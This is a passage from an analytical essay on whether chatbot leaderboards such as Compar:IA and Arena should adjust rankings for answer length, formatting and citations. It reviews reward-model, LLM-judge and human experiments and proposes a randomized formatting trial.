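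Medical answers are harder to judge. A thorough answer about a drug may list interactions and bold the symptoms that need urgent care. One standard deviation more bold text was worth 53 points on Compar:IA's health questions, compared with 35 across all topics. The bold text may help people find a warning, or it may only make the answer look authoritative. The clinicians in MedArena often said they valued depth and detail, which suggests that adjusting for length would discount something they wanted.

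### Prompts that call for length

If extra length helps only on some prompts, a correction could take the prompt into account. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) tried this with reward models in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They argue that a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a short one.

Their method trains one part of the reward model to score quality and another to score length. A third part uses the prompt to set the weight of the length score. They compared this adaptive model with an ordinary one and with two that suppress length on every prompt. One of those two is trained on data balanced by length, and the other discards its length score.

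| Reward model | Agreement with people | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Length score discarded | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that uniform corrections go too far on prompts that call for length. However, they sorted the test questions by whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer, not by whether the prompt called for length. Any model that relies less on length will tend to make more errors when people chose the longer answer and fewer when they chose the shorter one. The last two columns would therefore look much the same even if no prompt called for length.

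The fall in overall agreement is also ambiguous. The test measures how well each reward model predicts people's choices. Those choices reflect any unreasonable taste for length, so a perfect correction for that bias would make the predictions worse.

Better evidence comes from a separate comparison of questions about academia, cooking, baking and law. The link between length and people's ratings varied by subject, and the adaptive model's reliance on length followed that variation more closely than the uniform correction did. The adaptive model also beat both uniform corrections when the researchers repeated the training with two other base models, although it agreed with people slightly less often than the ordinary reward model did. These results support varying the correction by prompt, but they don't show how much of the length effect reflects quality for any given prompt.

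### Why Arena left search unadjusted

Analysts can rarely separate quality from appearance, but they can with citations, by checking whether each source supports the claim attached to it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209).

A language model checked each claim in about 800 conversations against the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant citations don't make an answer more reliable, so much of the effect on votes seems to come from the appearance of evidence. The analysis is correlational, though, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may have been better researched in other ways.

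More citations can also indicate lower quality. Miroyan and colleagues found that reasoning models, which did best on the site, cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages. If a single model also cites more when it filters badly, the citation coefficient will understate how much voters like citations for their own sake.

Length seems to be more closely connected with quality. Its coefficient was 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 for simple factual questions, where there is less to add. If people's taste for length itself were the same for all prompts, and extra length didn't make factual answers worse, at least 0.178 of the overall coefficient, just over half, would reflect quality. But people who want a single fact may have less patience with long answers, so the first assumption may not hold.

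In their summary of the findings for Arena's readers, King, Miroyan and Wu described the winning answers as "longer, more thorough". Adjusting for length would remove some of the credit for thoroughness.

On 26 August 2025, Arena made the Bradley-Terry ranking without style adjustment the default for search. It had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it wanted to study those effects before adjusting for them. As of 26 October 2026, the changelog recorded no return to adjustment. Arena didn't say that the adjustment had removed real quality, so its decision reflects doubt about the adjustment more than evidence against it. Without the adjustment, any votes a model gains from irrelevant citations also still count toward its score.

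### In defence of adjusting

Defenders of adjustment can reply that a developer whose model loses points for length can shorten its answers. This is a good reply when the extra length is padding. Cutting one unit of padding leaves Q unchanged and reduces M by one, so the adjusted strength, Q − kM, rises by k.

But the same formula rewards some cuts that make answers worse. If a developer removes material worth q per unit of length, the adjusted strength changes by k − q for each unit removed, so the rating falls only when q is greater than k. With k at 0.4, cutting one unit of explanation worth 0.3 raises the rating by 17 points.

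In RSI Arena, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra wrote much shorter answers in the second stage. It went from 21 points behind NVIDIA's version to 93 behind in the raw ranking, but the two stayed level after adjustment. People may have simply preferred longer answers, or they may have wanted the content that the shorter ones left out. The questions and opponents also changed between stages, so the ratings can't show which explanation is right.

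A stronger defence is that an imperfect adjustment can leave a smaller error than no adjustment. When A's mean length is one unit more than B's, the raw gap is wrong by d and the adjusted gap is wrong by k. If both are positive, the adjusted gap is closer to the truth whenever k is smaller than d, that is, whenever quality accounts for less than half of the style coefficient. So an analyst can have good reason to adjust without believing that k is zero.

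An analyst can also adjust for only part of the length effect. If the coefficient is 0.5 and the analyst knows only that k lies between 0 and 0.5, the raw gap and the fully adjusted gap could each be wrong by as much as 87 points. Subtracting half the length effect limits the error to 43 points.

Publishing both rankings also lets readers see what the adjustment changed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend this, and treat the difference between the two as a measure of how sensitive the ranking is to style. If a model gained 40 points from the adjustment, for example, readers can discount some of them. The raw ranking alone doesn't show how much a model gained from its style.

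### Warning signs

Several patterns should make an analyst suspect that a style coefficient includes quality:

- The coefficient has an implausible sign, as when people seem to prefer answers that take longer to load.
- The coefficient is larger on prompts where the feature is more useful, such as code blocks on coding requests.
- The length coefficient falls sharply when the analyst leaves out refusals, cut-off answers and other failures.
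- On prompts with known answers, adding a column for correctness shrinks the style coefficient. The part that disappears was probably quality.
- The models that lose most from the adjustment do especially well on difficult prompts or with expert judges.

None of these is conclusive. People may simply like a feature more on some prompts than on others, and voters may use length as a rough guide to correctness when they can't check the facts.

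A correlation between style and strength across models is weaker evidence of over-adjustment. On Compar:IA, the correlation between a model's average formatting and its rating was 0.60 before adjustment and 0.46 after. Better models may well format more, but the fit accounts for that. Over-adjustment depends on whether each model's more heavily formatted answers are better than its plainer ones.

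### Testing different values of k

Since the votes can't determine k, the analyst can try a range of values and see whether the ranking changes. If the fitted coefficient is c, an assumed k leaves c − k as the effect of style alone. The analyst fixes the coefficient at that value and fits the strengths again. For the two models with a coefficient of 0.5, this gives:

| Assumed k | Effect of length alone | A's lead in rating points |
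|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | −35 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −17 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 69 |

The order changes at k = 0.1, so B leads only if quality accounts for less than a fifth of the length coefficient. B's lead is doubtful if longer answers are often more complete.

A reader can estimate this tipping point from published ratings alone. When adjustment reverses the order of two models, divide the new leader's adjusted lead by the total change in the gap. For RSI Arena, the results are:

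| New leader and model it overtook | Lead before adjustment | Lead after adjustment | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-trained over NVIDIA's, stage 1 | −21 | 1 | 5% |
| Astra-trained over NVIDIA's, stage 2 | −93 | 7 | 7% |
| Astra-trained over DeepSeek-trained, stage 2 | −12 | 42 | 78% |

If quality accounted for as little as 7% of the style effect, the Astra-trained model would lose its adjusted lead over NVIDIA's version in both stages. It would keep its lead over the DeepSeek-trained model unless quality accounted for more than 78%. This shortcut assumes the same percentage for length, lists, headers and bold text. Length may be more closely related to quality than bold text is, so an analyst with the votes can drop that assumption by varying k for one feature at a time.

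The tipping point also leaves out sampling error. Even with k at zero, the Astra-trained model led NVIDIA's version in only 58% of the bootstrap samples from the second stage. A full sensitivity analysis repeats the bootstrap for each plausible k, including negative values, and reports the range that covers all the resulting intervals.

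## Testing an adjusted ranking against benchmarks and experiments

An analyst can't tell from the votes alone how much of a style coefficient reflects quality, so testing an adjusted ranking requires other evidence. The analyst can compare the ranking with scores on tests that have known answers, or change how models' responses look and see whether people vote differently. Zilinskas and colleagues used the first method in September 2026 with votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, and their results show why experiments are also necessary.

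### What the Compar:IA votes show

The data contain 137,293 votes on French-language conversations, not counting ties. In 11% of these conversations, the visitor kept chatting after the vote, so counting the formatting in the whole conversation would include text the voter hadn't yet seen. Zilinskas and colleagues rebuilt each answer as it stood when the visitor voted, without the model's hidden reasoning, and ranked the 116 models with at least 100 battles.

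Of the five formatting features, bold text was most strongly associated with votes. In a fit with only formatting and model identities, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, or 32 rating points. Adding length, readability, vocabulary variety and sentence structure reduced the estimate to 11.0%, or 18 points. Both estimates come from the same 127,092 battles, so a change of sample can't explain the drop. Nearly half of the first estimate reflected other features of the same answers, and an unmeasured feature could account for some of the rest.

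Vocabulary variety was the other stable predictor. One standard deviation more variety went with higher odds of winning under every measure:

| Measure of variety | Change in odds of winning |
|---|---|
| Different words within a moving 50-token window | +16.8% |
| The same, without common function words | +11.7% |
| The same, without capitalised words such as names | +13.3% |
| MTLD, another standard measure | +12.7% |

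A varied vocabulary may mean an answer repeats itself less or makes more specific points. Few readers would want a leaderboard to remove credit for either, so a strong and stable coefficient isn't enough reason to adjust for a feature.

Bold text still mattered less in longer conversations when the fit included all the features, while length and vocabulary variety changed less:

| One standard deviation more | After one question | After several |
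|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headers | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Length | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Vocabulary variety | +16.2% | +13.7% |

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that voters rely most on bold text and headers when they know little else about the two models. After several turns, voters have also seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. Differences between visitors who continue and those who stop could also contribute, as could the counting method, which adds up formatting over all the turns. A gap of five bold phrases is therefore a smaller relative difference in a long conversation than in a short one.

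Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Adjusting only for formatting, in a slightly larger set of battles, moved those two models by 19 and 18 places, so the choice of features mattered about as much as the decision to adjust.

### Seven capability benchmarks

If adjustment brings a ranking closer to what models can do, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks, matching only identical versions of each model. The table shows rank correlations with Compar:IA's ranking, before and after adjustment for formatting:

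| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Adjusted | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
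| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

The correlation fell on all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero. All seven comparisons use the same two rankings and many of the same models, so a few models could be responsible for most of the falls. The falls are therefore weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, for which the probability of seven falls by chance is 1 in 128. Adjusting for all the features lowered the correlation on six benchmarks and raised it on Aider Polyglot, again within the range of chance.

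Even a precise comparison with benchmarks wouldn't settle which ranking is better, because a correct adjustment can lower a ranking's correlation with capability. Suppose that capability accounts for half the variation in how much people like different models' answers when style is equal. A perfect equal-style ranking would then correlate at 0.71 with capability. Suppose also that formatting sways voters without helping them, that its effect varies between models as much as capability does, and that this effect correlates at 0.6 with capability because stronger models format more. The raw ratings would then correlate at 0.78 with capability, and they would agree better with the benchmarks because formatting indicates which models are strong.

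Agreement with another arena's adjusted ranking isn't decisive either, because both adjustments may share a mistake, as with Arena-Hard. Adjusting Compar:IA's ranking for formatting raised its correlation with Arena's style-adjusted French ranking from 0.701 to 0.773, but this increase could also be due to chance.

A ranking that looks plausible is even weaker evidence for an adjustment. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard, the adjustment that lifted GPT-5.3 to first place also left Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in fourth and dropped the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th. If GPT-5.3's rise counts in favour of the adjustment because it looks right, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall should count against it. The Epoch comparison can't settle this because it includes neither GPT-5.3 nor Flash Lite.

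### Reversing which answer is longer

An experiment can change an answer's presentation directly. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause, at three levels of quality. Their instructions for each level specified how deep, precise and complete the answer should be. Practising lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. But that answer was also longer 99.3% of the time, so these votes can't be used to separate the effect of quality from that of length.

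In a follow-up, the researchers kept each excellent answer and had Claude write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, the target for the longer version was 1,300. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs, each based on a pair they had judged before.

| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer wins when longer | Excellent answer wins when shorter |
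|---|---|---|---|
| Against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall fall was 26.7 points, with a wide 95% interval of 11.3 to 41.1 because only 12 people took part. To divide the original advantage between length and everything else, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the contribution of length and Q is the rest, in percentage points, then

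50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives an L of 13.3 and a Q of 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage. At equal length, the excellent answer would win 57% of the time. The interval for the share not due to length is 6% to 57%.

Yang and colleagues caution that the 66% doesn't measure length bias. The longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting them may have changed their quality in other ways. A control group could have judged the weaker answer rewritten at its original length, which would have shown the effect of rewriting alone.

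The size of the length gap seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was at most 337 words and 65.7% when it was more than 961. If voters respond mainly to which answer is longer, a contrast of +1 or −1 may fit their votes better than one that grows steadily with the gap.

### Rewritten answers and human readers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked people to compare two versions of the same answer. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, had GPT-4o answer them, and then had it rewrite the answers to be longer, to use lists or to contain more jargon. They used separate sets of questions to test flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

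Lists seem to win votes even when the content is meant to stay the same. In an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, preference models chose the list version 89.5% of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, so the majority must have preferred the list in roughly three quarters of the pairs or more. People didn't show the same preference for every feature. Across all five features, their choices had an average correlation of −0.12 with how much of the feature an answer contained, compared with +0.36 for a reward model.

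*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a weaker preference for formatting in a smaller check, which presented the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Two annotators, one of them Soumik, chose the Markdown version in 57% of their judgements of 30 pairs. On the same pairs, four of five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the LLMs' preference is a bias and not a response to better readability.

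Two people are too few to show how readers in general would choose, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The LLM judges' preference for Markdown was also strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that this pattern is consistent with Markdown really making answers easier to read, since headings and lists are more useful in a technical explanation than in a story.

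### Padding and truncating answers for LLM judges

LLM judges are easier to test because they can assess thousands of altered answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one answer at a time with redundant sentences. The table shows how padding changed an answer's share of the verdicts, in percentage points:

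| Judge | Better answer padded | Worse answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +13 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while the five judges from 2026 penalised it. Their penalty was small when the worse answer was padded, because that answer rarely won even without padding. A test that padded only the worse answers would therefore show almost no penalty from these judges.

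The penalty is less clearly a bias. The judges' instructions were to ignore length, but also to consider how helpful each answer was. Padding makes an answer less clear, so they may have been right to mark padded answers down.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses correctness as the standard. It tested reward models on school maths problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 or 480 words. A reward model that responds only to correctness should choose the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model chose the long version more often than the short one, while several newer models chose it less often. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers had overcorrected for the old preference for length.

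Soumik tested padding and truncation on the same five judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. In 25 other pairs, software cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer answer in the expansion pairs by 44, 40 and 24 percentage points. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one by 4 and 12 points, which could be chance with so few pairs. All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time.

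Some of the extra length in a leaderboard's ordinary comparisons is padding, and some is content the prompt asked for. If longer answers usually contain more of that content, the length coefficient can be positive even when the judge penalizes padding. Maintainers who change a leaderboard's judge should therefore run a new padding test, because a correction that suited GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 may be wrong for its successor.

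### When rewriting changes more than style

Most of these experiments use a language model to rewrite answers, and the rewriting can change more than the researchers intend. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, one padded answer about the price of a pen includes the phrase "presto, the pen's a dollar, dude", so a judge that rejects it may be reacting to the slang.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how such side effects can distort a result. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel, without changing anything else, but GPT-4o also corrected typing errors. For one review, the rewrite raised a reward model's score from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if the model prefers reviews that start with a consonant.

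Their solution is to rewrite the review again so that it starts with a vowel. The typing errors stay corrected, and the second rewrite also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect of zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to create their pairs. When Reber and colleagues applied it to real reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested.

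The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature under test. The first assumption is doubtful for length. If the first rewrite shortens a long answer and drops a useful fact, the second rewrite can't restore it, so neither rewrite has it and the comparison is fair. If the first rewrite lengthens a short answer and adds a useful fact, the second may remove it, and the comparison then counts the value of that fact as an effect of length.

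Several checks can reveal a faulty rewrite:

- Reverse the change and see whether scores return to their original level.
- Ask readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment whether both versions make the same claims.
- Rewrite some answers without changing their style, and test whether those rewrites also gain or lose votes.
- See whether a few rewrites cause most of the effect. When Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional rewrites, some changed nearly every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which may mean that some rewrites altered more than tone.

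For formatting, there is a simpler solution. A short program can remove headings, bold text and list markers without changing any of the words.

### A trial on a live arena

None of these experiments changed what visitors saw on a live leaderboard. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas do this by randomly varying the formatting of otherwise identical content. Such a trial could work as follows:

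1. The site draws two models at random, and both answer the visitor's prompt as usual.
2. For each answer separately, software decides at random whether to show the formatting or strip it. Code blocks and tables stay, because some answers would be unusable without them.
3. The visitor votes as usual. The site explains in its terms that it sometimes changes how answers look, but doesn't say when.
4. The site keeps votes on stripped answers out of the raw ranking, since the models didn't write them that way.

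The main outcome is the vote. Asking people to compare an answer with a copy stripped of its formatting would need fewer votes, but they would notice that the words were identical and might guess the purpose of the test.

The analysis needs two formatting columns instead of one:

log-odds that A beats B = a − b + d × shown + k × written

"Shown" is the difference in formatting that the voter sees, and "written" is the difference before any formatting is stripped. In ordinary battles the two are always equal, so the votes determine only d + k, the coefficient that leaderboards estimate now. Stripping the formatting from randomly chosen answers makes the two differ, so the trial can estimate d and k separately. The coefficient d is the effect of the formatting itself, while k reflects how much better a model's more heavily formatted answers are.

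The number of votes needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, if the two models are evenly matched:

| Effect of formatting | Formatted answer wins | Battles with one stripped answer | Trial battles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 54.3% | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 2,400 | 4,800 |
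| 10 points | 51.4% | 9,500 | 19,000 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 38,000 | 76,000 |

The total is twice as large because only half the battles have exactly one stripped answer. To detect an effect of 10 points, I would aim for about 30,000 battles, which allows for uneven matches, repeat voters and answers with no formatting to remove. Compar:IA has collected an average of about 30,000 decisive French votes every five months.

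Detecting a difference in the effect between two equal groups, such as easy and hard prompts, takes about four times as many votes as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Testing whether formatting matters less in longer conversations would take even more, because only about a ninth of Compar:IA's votes come from them.

### Using the trial's estimate

Once the trial has estimated d, the leaderboard can fix its formatting coefficient at that value and fit the models' strengths to the ordinary votes. This fit should leave out the "written" column, because including it would estimate k again and subtract the quality that accompanies formatting.

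Suppose the current coefficient is worth 30 rating points per standard deviation, but in the trial formatting itself is worth only 12. A model whose answers are typically 1.5 standard deviations more heavily formatted than its opponents' would then lose 18 points in the adjustment instead of 45. To carry the uncertainty in d into the ratings, each bootstrap repetition should re-estimate d from resampled trial battles.

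The trial can also test the adjusted ranking directly. In a quarter of the battles, both answers appear without formatting, so these votes show which model people prefer in plain text. The analyst can check whether the raw or the formatting-adjusted ranking predicts these votes more accurately. If the two rankings typically disagree by 30 points about the gap between a pair of models, about 1,050 of these battles should be enough to tell which is more accurate. Benchmarks can't provide this test because they don't measure people's preferences between answers in the same style.

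The result applies to answers as models write them now. A list stripped of its markers may read worse than a paragraph written as prose, so the trial could overstate how much formatting helps compared with well-written plain text.

Length needs a separate trial, because a program can't shorten an answer without removing words. Editors could trim answers by cutting only repetition and filler, and other readers could check that every claim remained. The difference in votes between the full and trimmed versions would then estimate the effect of padding.

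Neither trial shows whether a feature helps readers or only impresses them, because either kind of feature would win votes. The site could test this by asking some visitors to use the answer, for instance to find the third step in a repair, and comparing their speed and accuracy with and without formatting.

### What to publish

A leaderboard should publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, calculated from the same votes. It should also give the change in each model's rating, with a confidence interval for that change. Readers can't work out that interval from the separate intervals for the raw and adjusted ratings, because the errors in the two ratings are correlated. On Compar:IA, adjusting for formatting changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models by more than chance would explain, even though the raw and adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985. A significant change shows that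 the adjustment reliably moves a model, but not that its new position is more accurate.

The operators should fix the list of features and the rules for counting them before they see the rankings. Five formatting features can be combined into 31 adjustments, and someone who tries several can choose the ranking that looks most sensible. When the operators add a feature later, they should announce the date in advance and keep publishing the old ranking for a while, so that readers can tell a change in method from a change in the models.

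Leaderboard operators should publish every style coefficient with its uncertainty interval and units, and state whether it comes from ordinary votes or an experiment. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend stating what the adjustment removes and presenting it as a choice. For example, a note above the table could read: "This ranking compares models at equal length and formatting. It may remove some credit for complete or well-organised answers."
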